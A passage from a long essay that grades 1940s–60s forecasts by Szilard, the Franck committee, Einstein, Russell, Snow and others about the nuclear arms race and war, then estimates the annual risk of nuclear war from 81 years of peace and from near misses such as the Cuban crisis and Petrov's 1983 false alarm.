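Szilard thought that bombs with a ten-mile radius would take further inventions, and that it was "by no means certain" physicists would make them in the next few years. But he would decline, "with regret", to promise that bombs wouldn't reach ten miles within ten years.

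He was right to decline. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a 10.4-megaton hydrogen device, which by his formula has a radius of 10.1 miles. It weighed about 80 tons, too heavy to use as a weapon. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton device, with a radius of 11.4 miles, that was small enough for a bomber to carry. It began regular production of large hydrogen bombs that October, eleven months before Szilard's ten years were up.

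Norris and Cochran put the total explosive power of American weapons at 73 megatons in 1953 and 2,880 megatons in 1955. Over those two years, the average weapon grew from roughly 50 kilotons to roughly a megaton.

The Franck committee did not explicitly forecast the hydrogen bomb, though its members may have had it in mind. They called the coming weapon a million times more destructive than the German rocket bomb, which carried about a ton of explosive. That would make its yield about a megaton, or about fifty times that of the Nagasaki bomb. Wellerstein thinks the army censor changed "million" to "thousand" because the larger number was a clue to a hydrogen bomb.

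In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of his main scientific advisers. Four scientists then tried to explain to the public what it would mean, in a radio discussion printed as *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). Bethe said nobody could be sure the bomb would work, but he expected it to take several years and to be at least a hundred times as powerful as existing bombs. Assuming it was a thousand times as powerful, he concluded that one bomb could destroy greater New York. Seitz added that people twenty miles away would suffer severe burns.

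Bethe was right about the time and the size. Seitz was less accurate. He predicted that bombs in the testing stage would not be much bigger than ordinary ones, but an experiment in 1951 was already about ten times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and the full test of 1952 was about 500 times as powerful. The scientists did well here, but they were forecasting a weapon that the government had already ordered, whereas Szilard had known much less in 1945.

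### Missiles

Oelrich's introduction to *One World or None* for the Federation of American Scientists correctly credits Ridenour with predicting cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless planes. But the German flying bombs that hit London in 1944 were already simple cruise missiles. Anyone who expected new versions to fly farther and carry atomic bombs would have made an equally good forecast.

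In December 1945 Vannevar Bush told a Senate committee that he didn't think anyone in the world knew how to build a 3,000-mile rocket that could carry an atomic bomb across an ocean and land precisely on a city. He was confident that nobody would build one for a very long time, and he wanted Americans to leave such rockets out of their thinking.

The Soviets flew an intercontinental rocket in August 1957, less than twelve years later. The first American one went on alert in California on 31 October 1959. Bush was telling senators what they could safely ignore, and a country that ignored long-range rockets for twelve years would have had none when its rival did. That counts against his forecast even though he gave no number of years and a defender could say that twelve years is a very long time in rocketry.

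Bush was right about the accuracy of rockets in 1945, but he didn't allow for the hydrogen bomb. Szilard's formula gives a 20-kiloton bomb a destructive radius of about 1.3 miles, so a rocket carrying one would not destroy its target if it landed three miles away. The first American intercontinental missile had a 1.4-megaton warhead with a destructive radius of 5.2 miles, so it could miss by three miles and still destroy its target.

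The chemist Harrison Brown underestimated missiles too. In the 1950 broadcast, he considered inland cities such as Chicago and Detroit much safer than coastal ones because there was room around them for radar screens and fighter bases. Bethe asked whether guided missiles might reach inland cities too. Within ten years they could, and fighters could not stop them.

### Urey on secrecy and liberty

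In a summing-up chapter of *One World or None*, Harold Urey worried more about what the arms race would do before any bombs fell. According to TIME's summary, he predicted that Americans would lose their liberties under a rigid military dictatorship. Generals would confer in secret and control homes and industries, while secret police hunted for spies. The same would happen in other countries, "and the end will be deadly fear everywhere".

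Oelrich thinks Urey was "right on target" about fear and secrecy, and strong evidence supports Urey on secrecy. A 1946 American law automatically made information about bomb design secret, no matter who came up with it. From 1947 the government checked the loyalty of its employees, and in 1953 it executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviets. The government kept the size of its early stockpile secret until 1993. Some governments have recently become more secretive again. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would stop too, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

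Urey was wrong about dictatorship. Americans kept electing their governments, and a civilian commission took charge of making the bombs. The head of the Soviet secret police ran his country's atomic project, but Stalin had built his police state long before there was a bomb. The forecast of "deadly fear everywhere" is harder to judge. It was probably exaggerated, though many people were frightened in 1950 and 1962.

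### Whether the race had to happen

Einstein said in February 1950 that the "ghostlike character" of the arms race lay in its "apparently compulsory trend", with every step seeming to follow unavoidably from the one before. The word "apparently" leaves open whether the trend really was compulsory, in which case the scientists had found something like a law, or whether they had described a series of political decisions as though nobody had made them.

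The start of the race was probably almost unavoidable. Stalin ordered his crash program in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch presented the American plan for international control. It's hard to imagine what the Americans could have offered in those two weeks that would have stopped him. The same seems true of the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had been working on one since at least 1948, before Bethe complained in the 1950 broadcast that the United States had more or less forced the Soviets to follow by announcing its program.

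The arms race grew so large partly because the United States did more than keep up with the Soviet Union. Between 1950 and 1960 the American stockpile rose from 369 warheads to more than 20,000, while the Soviet one rose from 5 to about 1,600. The Americans built weapons for battlefields, ships and air defense as well as for cities. Norris and Cochran also blame the habit of planning for every contingency. Each early bomb had only one yield, so planners who wanted a choice needed several bombs for each plane. Designers made the yield adjustable in the 1960s, which reduced the number of bombs needed.

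The American nuclear stockpile shrank by a quarter between 1967 and 1986, while the Soviet stockpile grew to more than five times its 1967 size. If each side had to answer the other's every step, the American stockpile should have grown too.

The smaller nuclear powers are even better evidence that the scale of the arms race was a choice. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia built 97 percent of the more than 125,000 warheads made since 1945. Britain, France and China all had powerful enemies but settled for a few hundred each. They were poorer than the superpowers, and Britain and France had an American ally, but all three could have built many more.

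After 1986 the superpowers cut back too, and the world total fell from about 70,300 warheads to about 12,200 at the beginning of 2026, a reduction of 83 percent. This happened without a world government or an authority that owned the uranium mines. The stockpiles fell because the political rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had driven the race, ended, although officials tend to credit treaties. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

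The arms race could resume. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and all nine nuclear powers are modernizing their arsenals, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The world total of warheads still falls each year, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. The number available for military use rose by about 130 in 2025 to 9,745, partly because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate for Russia. China has about 620 warheads and is building more.

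The Franck committee thought that governments could prevent the arms race by agreement, and that only a lack of trust stood in the way. It was wrong to leave out most of the possibilities between no race and an unlimited one. Governments could also stop at a few hundred warheads, or build tens of thousands and later scrap most of them.

### Verdicts

| Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
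| Franck's committee | Without international control, a race begins by the morning after the first demonstration | Right |
| Franck's committee | Other countries draw even in 8 or 10 years | Wrong for numbers of warheads, nearly right for weapon design |
| Franck's committee | A substantial American stockpile in 5 or 6 years | Right |
| Franck's committee | A 20-kiloton bomb in ten years | Wrong (it took five weeks) |
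| Franck's committee | A bomb under a ton that destroys more than five, or more than ten, square miles within ten years | Right for five, partly right for ten |
| Szilard | The Soviets can probably destroy every major American city by September 1951 | Wrong |
| Szilard | No promise that the radius will stay under ten miles for ten years | Not testable, since he made no prediction, but his caution was justified |
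| Bethe | A hydrogen bomb, if it works, takes several years and is at least 100 times as powerful | Right |
| Ridenour | Cruise missiles | Right, but easy |
| Bush | No accurate 3,000-mile rocket for a very long time | Wrong, unless twelve years counts as very long |
| Urey | Secrecy, fear and military dictatorship | Partly right |

The scientists greatly overestimated how fast Soviet stockpiles would grow, but in 1945 the Franck committee greatly underestimated how fast bombs would become more powerful.

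## The warning that war would come without world government

The Franck committee had secretly called war "likely" if an arms race began. By the autumn of 1945, some atomic scientists were telling the public that war was certain unless nations gave up their sovereignty. Giving up sovereignty went far beyond international control of atomic energy, because a world government would also have taken over the armies and the right to declare war.

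### What people said, and on what conditions

"As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable," Einstein said in the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945. Mueller quotes the line as an example of an "evangelical certainty" that scientists would never have used about the physical world. He leaves out the next sentence, in which Einstein said he wasn't predicting when war would come, only that it was sure to. In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) wrote that nobody had accomplished anything since the first bomb to make the world safer from war.

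Oppenheimer offered the same choice in October 1945, when he told the staff of Los Alamos that the peoples of the world "must unite or they will perish". He gave no date either. In Realist Revolt's *Wrong Guesses*, Ward Hayes Wilson repeats a story that Oppenheimer told friends the bomb would make war impossible. If he did, that forecast was wrong too. Wilson counts more than 100 wars since 1945, though none was an all-out war between great powers.

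According to Inkstick, an online foreign policy magazine, four scientists at Oak Ridge wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics to ask how the world might set up a government, and more than 100 replied. The four argued that no confederation could keep a lasting peace, and that nations would have to hand over "all of their external sovereignty" soon "if another war is to be averted".

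The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was gloomier. In *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945), his first known comment on the bomb, he was already convinced that another war was inevitable. He considered a world government formed by agreement, then one that the United States would impose by force while it alone had the bomb. He ended by hoping that the next war would leave one power strong enough to keep the peace.

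Russell added a deadline in his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind". He wrote that by the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", either human life would have ended, the survivors of a catastrophe would have gone back to barbarism, or a single government would hold all the major weapons of war. UnHerd (2021) lists ten possible reasons why this forecast turned out wrong, including deterrence and luck.

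C. P. Snow, the novelist and former physicist, made the best-known forecast with a date. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960), he described two courses. In the first, governments would accept limits on nuclear arms, at some risk, starting with an agreement to stop tests. In the second, there would be no such agreement, the arms race would accelerate and other countries would join in. Snow called it a certainty that on this second course, within ten years at the most, "some of those bombs are going off". When Mueller discusses the warning, he says that it depended on the failure to reach an agreement, but he omits this condition in his preface.

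Neither Russell nor Snow had worked on the bomb, so their forecasts shouldn't count against the atomic scientists. But Snow claimed a scientist's authority for his, saying that scientists knew the danger with "the certainty of statistical truth".

### The argument for world government

Few of these people set out their reasoning in full, but it went roughly like this:

1. Sovereign states that are strong enough to fight each other will do so sooner or later.
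2. States at war use every weapon they have.
3. Several states will soon have atomic bombs, and there is no defense against them.
4. So the next great war will destroy civilization.
5. Only a world government can prevent that war, because only a world government would end national sovereignty.

Therefore either sovereignty ends or civilization does.

Other countries did get the bomb, and nobody has found a defense against a large attack. But in 1945 people already had reason to doubt that states at war use every weapon they have. The main powers in Europe had stocks of poison gas throughout the war and didn't use them against each other's armies. The Franck committee itself had pointed out that the United States held large amounts of gas and wasn't using it.

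Nuclear powers have since fought many wars without using the bomb. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, and Wilson notes that neither could find a way to use its nuclear weapons to advantage. Mueller thinks nuclear powers held back at least as much because they lacked good targets as because of moral scruples. An American study during the Korean War found that troops could very rarely locate large masses of enemy soldiers in time to bomb them.

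The worse mistake was the belief that great powers must sooner or later fight each other, which was natural because they had done so for centuries. Einstein thought the bomb made war more destructive but no less likely. Yet the scientists were also warning that the next war would ruin both sides, and if governments believed them, they had a strong new reason not to start it. The more convincing this warning was, the less safely the scientists could assume that governments would behave as they had before.

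A government may stumble into a war it doesn't want, but that risk doesn't make war inevitable.

Frederick Dunn, who directed Yale's institute of international studies, saw problems with the remedy in his introduction to Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946), *The Absolute Weapon*. He praised the physicists for making the public see how urgent the problem was, but thought they tended to expect "mechanical answers" because they were used to getting them in physics. No supreme power could impose control on everyone, so nations would have to agree to it. The more nations kept such an agreement, the more another could gain by secretly building bombs.

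Dunn was writing about treaties to control the bomb, but his objection is even stronger against world government, which would require nations to give up far more. If they trusted one another enough to hand over their armies, they would probably be in little danger of war already. A common government doesn't guarantee peace either, as the American Civil War showed. Teller's objection to mixing politics with physics applies more to this warning than to any other part of the scientists' message.

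### The outcome that Brodie and Viner described

Some writers saw very early that hostile states might arm themselves with atomic bombs and still not fight. *The Absolute Weapon*, a book by five Yale authors, assumed that the only likely arms race was between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some scientists thought such a race was the worst thing that could happen. According to TIME's review, the Yale group thought it would be worse for only one nation to have the bomb, because only then could a government use it with impunity.

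Bernard Brodie, who edited the book, argued that peace might last if aggressors had reason to fear retaliation, since without that fear they would be tempted to use the bomb. The first step in American security was therefore to make sure that the country could hit back in kind after an attack, he wrote in a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2012) reprints. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* quotes his most famous line, that the armed forces had so far existed mainly to win wars but from now on their "chief purpose must be to avert" them.

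The economist Jacob Viner reached much the same view. In *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations*, a January 1946 paper that the American Philosophical Society republished in 2024, he hoped for peace through careful diplomacy among the great powers, with support for the United Nations. The main objection was that striking first would bring an advantage, and everyone agreed that it would. But according to Stanford lecture slides on the paper, Viner expected countries to keep their atomic forces in more than one place. If both sides could still fire after being hit, it would make little difference whose cities were destroyed at nine in the morning and whose at noon.

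Szilard had made that objection before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. In a memorandum of March 1945, which he took to the future Secretary of State James Byrnes that May, he wrote that the greatest danger in a race with the Soviet Union was a preventive war. Each country would fear the other might strike first, and "no amount of good will" might be enough to prevent war. This is a better argument than Einstein's because it explains why governments might start a war they knew would be a disaster.

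Whether Szilard or Viner was right depended on whether a country could retaliate after a surprise attack. Nobody could be sure in 1945. Szilard's worry was reasonable in the 1950s, when bombers stood on a limited number of airfields, but it became much less reasonable once both sides had missiles they could hide or move. Szilard himself accepted this, and in "How to Live with the Bomb and Survive" (1960) he forecast a stalemate between forces that neither side could destroy. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, reports that Szilard thought about 12 Soviet missiles and perhaps 40 American weapons might be enough to deter an all-out attack.

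Brodie and Viner didn't promise peace. Brodie wrote that he had no illusions about a purely military solution, and his colleague Arnold Wolfers began his chapter, *The Atomic Bomb and Soviet-American Relations*, with the fear of a third world war. The Yale group also made mistakes. According to TIME's summary, they expected that a war might drag on as a stalemate after both sides had lost their industries, which is hard to imagine with thousands of hydrogen bombs. Still, Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) concludes that, despite some incorrect predictions, nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future. That seems fair on the question of war.

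Ivan Oelrich, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, suggests why so many scientists missed this. He thinks *One World or None* assumed a world like the one before 1914, with several wary great powers and shifting alliances, instead of a Cold War between two. Deterrence would be harder among many nuclear powers because each government would have more rivals to watch and might not know which allies would stand by it. Oelrich adds that the contributors thought deterrence much less certain than it later seemed to be, and feared that leaders would treat atomic bombs as just bigger bombs.

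This explains the book better than it explains Szilard, who contributed to it. He had been writing about a contest between the United States and the Soviet Union since March 1945, but he didn't expect that it could go on for more than forty years without a war between them. The Franck committee had also considered deterrence and thought it wouldn't work.

### Whether the bomb was needed to keep the peace

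Mueller thinks that the United States and the Soviet Union would have stayed out of a major war even if nobody had invented the bomb. Both had emerged from the Second World War dominant in their own regions and fairly content with the result. Soviet leaders wanted to spread communism, but mainly through revolution and subversion. They also knew how much American industry could produce in a long war, because the United States had sent them 409,526 trucks and 1,966 locomotives during the Second World War. Mueller compares nuclear war to a jump from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to a jump from the fifth floor. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who is reasonably happy with life will avoid both.

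He supports this with a war game that the strategist Thomas Schelling ran for senior American officials in 1961. Schelling kept adding provocations, but he could not get a war started because the players on both sides calmed things down every time. The game doesn't help much in deciding what would have happened without the bomb, since the players knew that both sides had it.

The obvious objection to Mueller's argument is that horror at the First World War did not prevent the second. Mueller answers that the countries responsible for the second war wanted territory, whereas the victors of 1945 mostly had what they wanted. That is a good answer for the leaders who ruled after 1945, but it makes peace depend on who those leaders were. Mueller concedes that nuclear weapons might be useful insurance against another Hitler.

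No one can test whether the Cold War would have stayed peaceful without the bomb. Mueller is probably right that neither side ever wanted a major war, but it's less clear that the memory of World War II would have made them as careful in every crisis as the fear of nuclear war did. Einstein's forecast fails either way. If Mueller is right, sovereign great powers can keep the peace even without the threat of atomic retaliation.

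### Szilard's two alarms

By 1947, more and more Americans who thought for themselves were telling Szilard in private that war with Russia was inevitable. In *To Stalin*, an open letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he warned that once the American people closed their minds on the subject, war would in fact become inevitable. Those working for peace would begin to feel that they were only delaying a war that would be more terrible the later it came.

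Szilard warned that if relations kept getting worse for another six months, events would "more likely than not" slip out of both governments' control. After that, it might take only a few years before some general or admiral caused an incident that led to war. He wanted Stalin to speak directly to the American public, perhaps once a month, and to offer a complete postwar settlement. A law of 1799 restricts private dealings with foreign governments, so Szilard asked the Attorney General for permission to send Stalin the letter. He didn't get permission, and published the letter as an article instead.

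Relations did get worse. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviets blockaded West Berlin. Many Americans kept telling pollsters they expected another world war. But the two governments kept control of events, so Szilard's forecast, which he had hedged, was wrong.

Even so, it was reasonable for him to worry about fatalism, which the scientists had helped to cause. They had said that war was certain without world government, and by 1947 there was clearly not going to be one. A reader who believed them might well conclude that the United States should fight while it still had the only bombs. Szilard refused to consider a preventive war, but Russell had already considered using the American monopoly to impose a world government.

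Eugene Rabinowitch, the *Bulletin*'s editor, was about as pessimistic in a comment printed with the letter. He wrote that only the "miracle" of a comprehensive settlement could prevent war, and recalled that Fermi had defined a miracle as an event with a 10 percent chance of happening. If he meant this literally, he was putting the chance of war at about 90 percent. Hardly anyone else gave a number, but his is less useful because he didn't give a timeframe.

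The scientists may not have believed all this, since people who want to frighten the public have a motive to exaggerate. Mueller quotes Rabinowitch's aim of "scaring men into rationality", and another scientist's view that the only dependable tactic was "the preaching of doom". Oppenheimer hoped that terror would help to unite nations.

Szilard acted on his beliefs. On 17 November 1961 he told an audience at Harvard that the chances of getting through the next two years without war were "slim". Eleven months later the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he left Washington for Geneva. He arrived with 15 suitcases and introduced himself to the head of the physics laboratory CERN as "the first refugee from the Third World War", according to the European Molecular Biology Organization. By December he was back in Washington. In 1963 he wrote to a friend that if he stayed there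 until the bombs fell, on his deathbed he would think himself "not a hero but a fool".

Szilard packed 15 suitcases for the trip, which shows that he took the danger seriously and wasn't just trying to impress an audience. But we can't tell from the trip how likely he thought war was, because even a 10 percent chance of dying that week would have been reason enough to leave a city that was likely to be a target.

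He expected war by 1963 even though he had forecast a stalemate in 1960. He had explained the difference in a 1957 draft. He thought that neither side would start an all-out war on purpose, but that a local war fought with atomic weapons would probably grow into one. The two years ended in November 1963 without a war of either kind between the superpowers.

### Snow's arithmetic

Snow, by contrast, argued that if enough states made enough bombs, some would go off through "accident, or folly, or madness", even if no government wanted a war or fought one.

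There is real mathematics behind this. If the chance of an explosion is *p* each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one explosion in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance each year | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 26% | 95% | Practically certain |

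A risk of 1 percent a year, which most people would ignore in any one year, does add up to a better-than-even chance over a lifetime of seventy years. But Snow's forecast was for ten years. If "certain" means at least 95 percent, his forecast required a yearly risk of about 26 percent, or 37 percent if it means 99 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would take about 300 years to reach 95 percent.

A yearly risk of 26 percent may not have looked absurd in 1960, when the two superpowers had about 22,000 warheads between them. Each warhead would have needed only a 1 in 73,000 chance of going off in a given year to produce that risk. If the chance was instead 1 in 73 million, the risk over ten years was only 0.3 percent. Snow knew the formula for calculating the total risk, but he couldn't use statistics to determine which chance per warhead was closer to the truth.

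He also assumed, as people who call war inevitable usually do, that the risk would not fall. If it started at 5 percent a year and halved every ten years, because engineers fitted better locks and governments learned to handle crises, there would be about a 36 percent chance that no bomb ever went off. If the risk stayed at 5 percent, a bomb would be bound to go off eventually.

Snow's use of the word "certain" mattered to his case for a test ban. He admitted that limiting arms was risky, but said that a sane man would not hesitate between a risk and a certainty. If both courses were only risky, he would have had to argue that failing to limit arms was the greater risk, though he may have been right that it was.

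Snow's forecast can't be tested literally because part of its condition wasn't met. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. But Snow had called a test agreement only a "token" of the real limits he wanted, and those didn't come in the 1960s. The superpowers built thousands more warheads, and France and China joined the race. No bomb exploded by accident or in war, so in substance he was wrong.

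### Diplomats, historians and the public

Other people besides the atomic scientists also expected another world war. In 1945 Joseph Grew, an experienced American diplomat, called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world." Stalin expected Germany to recover and fight his country again. Mueller describes a popular belief that a third world war would come about twenty years after the second, because about twenty years had separated the first two. A similarly simple guess had predicted the Soviet bomb well, but the third world war didn't come.

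| Forecaster | Forecast | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew, 1945 | War with the Soviet Union is certain | None | Not testable (no date) |
| Einstein, 1945 | War is inevitable | Powerful nations remain sovereign | Not testable (no date) |
| Szilard, 1947 | Governments will probably lose control, and war may follow in a few years | Relations worsen for six more months | Wrong |
| Arnold Toynbee, historian, 1950 | The Second World War was not the climax of a series of ever worse wars | None | Not testable (no date) |
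| Russell, 1950 | Extinction, barbarism or world government by the end of the century | Nothing "unforeseeable" happens | Wrong |
| Herman Kahn, strategist, about 1960 | A cataclysm before 2000, perhaps before 1965 | No "more serious and sober thought" about strategy | Not testable |
| Snow, 1960 | Some bombs go off within ten years | No test agreement, a faster race, more countries | Wrong in substance |
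| Szilard, 1961 | Two years without war are unlikely | None | Wrong |
| Hans Morgenthau, political scientist, 1979 | The world is moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war | None | Not testable (no date) |
| Many Americans in polls, 1945 to 1963 | Another world war within 25 years | None | Wrong |

Russell's only possible excuse is that he allowed for something unforeseeable happening. Deterrence doesn't qualify, because Brodie and Viner had described it in print four years before his essay. Kahn's condition is so vague that his forecast could hardly be proved wrong, since he could explain either outcome by how hard people had thought.

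The scientists did no worse than their contemporaries, and in one way they did better, because Einstein and Oppenheimer told people what they could do to prevent the war. Morgenthau, one of the most respected writers on international politics, said in 1979 that he didn't believe anything could be done. Some officials were instead too optimistic. Wilson recalls that Byrnes thought the bomb would guarantee success in negotiations, just before the United States failed to get its way over Europe.

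The scientists spoke with far more authority than the public but were no better at forecasting war. Their knowledge of physics gave them no advantage, and a political scientist and an economist made the best forecasts.

### One world or none

As a forecast, "one world or none" had no deadline, so a defender can always say that "none" may still come. But the people who used such language in the 1940s were not talking about the distant future. The Oak Ridge group wanted a world government soon because they thought another war would otherwise come, and Russell gave the same choice a deadline of fifty years. Eighty years after the book appeared, there is no world government and civilization has not been ruined.

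Over those eighty years, rival governments kept their sovereignty and their bombs and didn't use the bombs on each other, so the slogan was wrong to allow only two outcomes. That doesn't prove the danger was small.

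## How to judge a warning about a war that has not happened

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945. Those 81 years are evidence about the annual probability of nuclear war. They are strong evidence against forecasts that war was almost certain to come soon, but hardly any evidence against an estimate that the risk has been about 1 percent a year.

### What 81 quiet years rule out

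As with Snow's forecast, if the annual probability *p* never changes, the chance of *n* years without a nuclear war is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of war each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

If the risk of nuclear war were a constant 3.6 percent a year, the chance of 81 years without one would be 5 percent, so constant risks much higher than that are hard to believe. A constant risk of 1 percent a year is easy to believe. It would have made a war by now slightly more likely than not, but would still have left a 44 percent chance of avoiding one. Starting the count at the first Soviet test in 1949, when a second country got the bomb, raises that chance only to 46 percent.

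Bayes' theorem turns this into a rule for changing one's mind. Suppose that in 1945 someone thought it equally likely that the risk was 5 percent a year or 0.5 percent. The chance of 81 quiet years is 1.6 percent on the first view and 67 percent on the second. The probability that the high-risk view is correct is now

0.016 / (0.016 + 0.67) ≈ 2%

Even someone who started out 90 percent sure of the high-risk view should now be only about 17 percent sure of it. But if the two views were annual risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the same 81 years would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50 percent to 32 percent.

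The risk can't have been constant. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that the chance of war in any year depends on that year's politics, and that war is most likely when tensions are high. If the risk was one in three in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and 0.5 percent in each of the other 80 years, the chance of getting through all 81 years without nuclear war would be 45 percent, almost the same as with a steady risk of 1 percent a year. Counting the years without nuclear war can't distinguish between these two histories, even though an ordinary year is only half as dangerous in the first.

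The absence of a third world war, nuclear or not, is weaker evidence against the warnings than it looks. *What Are the Odds* (Lundgren, 2013) uses a list of nine general wars among the great powers between 1495 and 1945, which implies a 2.6 percent chance of a new general war in any year that began without one. At that rate, the chance of going 81 years without a general war was 12 percent. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) measures wars by battle deaths instead, and simulates histories in which the risk of a large war never changes. Most of these histories contain a stretch at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. Something may well have made the great powers more careful after 1945, but the length of the peace doesn't prove it.

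### Near misses

Counting the years without nuclear war treats 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, like any other year. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public key cryptography, compares the nuclear age to a coin that has come up tails 66 times in a row, once for each year without nuclear war. Someone who also knew that the coin had once teetered on its edge would know more about the chance of heads. The teetering tosses stand for near misses, which are accidents, false alarms and crises that could have led to nuclear use but did not.

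The best known case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reportedly put it at 1 percent. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than thirty, although they had much the same information.

Both also lacked an important fact. According to *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), no American knew that the Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo. American ships dropped depth charges on one of them to make it surface. Some accounts say its commander, Valentin Savitsky, gave the order to ready the torpedo and that a second officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine never came close to firing. Baum and colleagues cite both versions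 without choosing between them.

The facts of the 1983 false alarm are clearer, but their meaning is not. On 26 September, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of a warning bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He had no hard evidence and was breaking standard procedure. Investigators later found that sunlight had set off the sensors. Years afterwards, Petrov explained that the system was only months old, that attacking with five missiles made no sense, and that he had "a funny feeling in my gut".

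Analysts disagree about whether luck or safeguards kept past nuclear crises and false alarms from leading to war. Chatham House, the London policy institute, credits luck, arguing that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais credits safeguards. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had been careful and that none of the incidents came very close to war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

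The number of false alarms isn't enough to judge the risk of nuclear war. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reports 1,152 between 1977 and 1984. None led to war, so the warning system was surely good at recognizing the routine ones. But if each alarm had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in war, the risk over those eight years was still 11 percent, or about 1.4 percent a year. A sample of 1,152 alarms is too small to measure a 1 in 10,000 chance.

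Some near misses may also still be secret. Bennett, writing on how case studies can help assess nuclear risk, notes that secrecy leaves every list of close calls incomplete and biased.

Petrov's decision supports a higher estimate of the risk only to the extent that another officer might have decided differently and his superiors would then have launched. Both are plausible, but neither is known. The near misses make an annual risk of one in a million very hard to believe. They help much less in choosing between 0.1 percent and 1 percent, because that choice depends on how the people involved would have behaved if things had gone slightly worse.

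### From near misses to a number

Several people have tried to estimate the probability of nuclear war from near misses anyway. One method breaks the path to war into steps and multiplies their chances. Baum and colleagues describe a calculation that Hellman made in 2008 for crises like the Cuban missile crisis. He estimated that events which could set off such a crisis happen 0.06 times a year and that a third of them do, which gives a crisis about every fifty years. He then supposed that between 10 and 50 percent of such crises would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that between 10 and 50 percent of those uses would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.02 to 0.5 percent chance per year of full-scale war by this one route. The first two figures come from history, though from only three events, while the last two are guesses and account for the whole 25-fold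 range.

Lundgren made a more elaborate estimate. For crises, he averaged Kennedy's odds with Bundy's to get a starting estimate of 21 percent for Cuba. He then lowered it to 7.5 percent, because neither that crisis nor the others of the Cold War had led to a major military attack. He weighted each accident and false alarm by how dangerous it was, for a total of 100 units of risk, and counted one of them, Petrov's, as a case in which the system had mistaken a false alarm for an attack. He concluded that the crises and mishaps of the Cold War had carried a 44 percent chance of nuclear war, or 1.3 percent a year. When he allowed for crises that could have happened but didn't, and for a conventional war turning nuclear, the figure rose to 61 percent, or 2.1 percent a year.

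Leaving out the Petrov incident lowers Lundgren's estimate of the risk from mishaps from 35 percent to 15. Leaving out Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet leaders may have taken for cover for an attack, lowers it only to 33. A large part of his estimate therefore depends on counting the Petrov incident as a failure, even though the officer on duty judged correctly. Lundgren also halved or doubled all seven assumptions behind the 44 percent at once. Choosing the changes that lowered the risk gave 7 percent, and choosing those that raised it gave 91 percent. Over the 44 years of the Cold War, that is about 0.2 to 5.4 percent a year.

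Hellman's more recent, simpler argument rules out an annual risk of 10 percent because decades have passed without a nuclear war. It rules out 0.1 percent because the world could then expect to survive about a thousand years of present policies, including perhaps ten crises as bad as Cuba. That leaves about 1 percent, give or take a factor of three. His upper limit is sound, but the lower one assumes, without showing it, that the world would be unlikely to survive ten such crises. If Bundy was right that a crisis like Cuba carries a 1 percent risk, the combined risk from ten of them is less than 10 percent.

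His co-author Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet, thinks numbers are unnecessary and that any risk of this kind is unacceptable. But governments have to choose between policies that all carry some risk. Keeping missiles ready to launch, for example, may deter an attack while making an accident more likely, so the choice depends on which danger is greater.

### Survivorship

Baum and colleagues argue that the years without a nuclear war make the world look safer than it is. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to look back, so anyone who does will always find that no such war has happened, however dangerous their past was.

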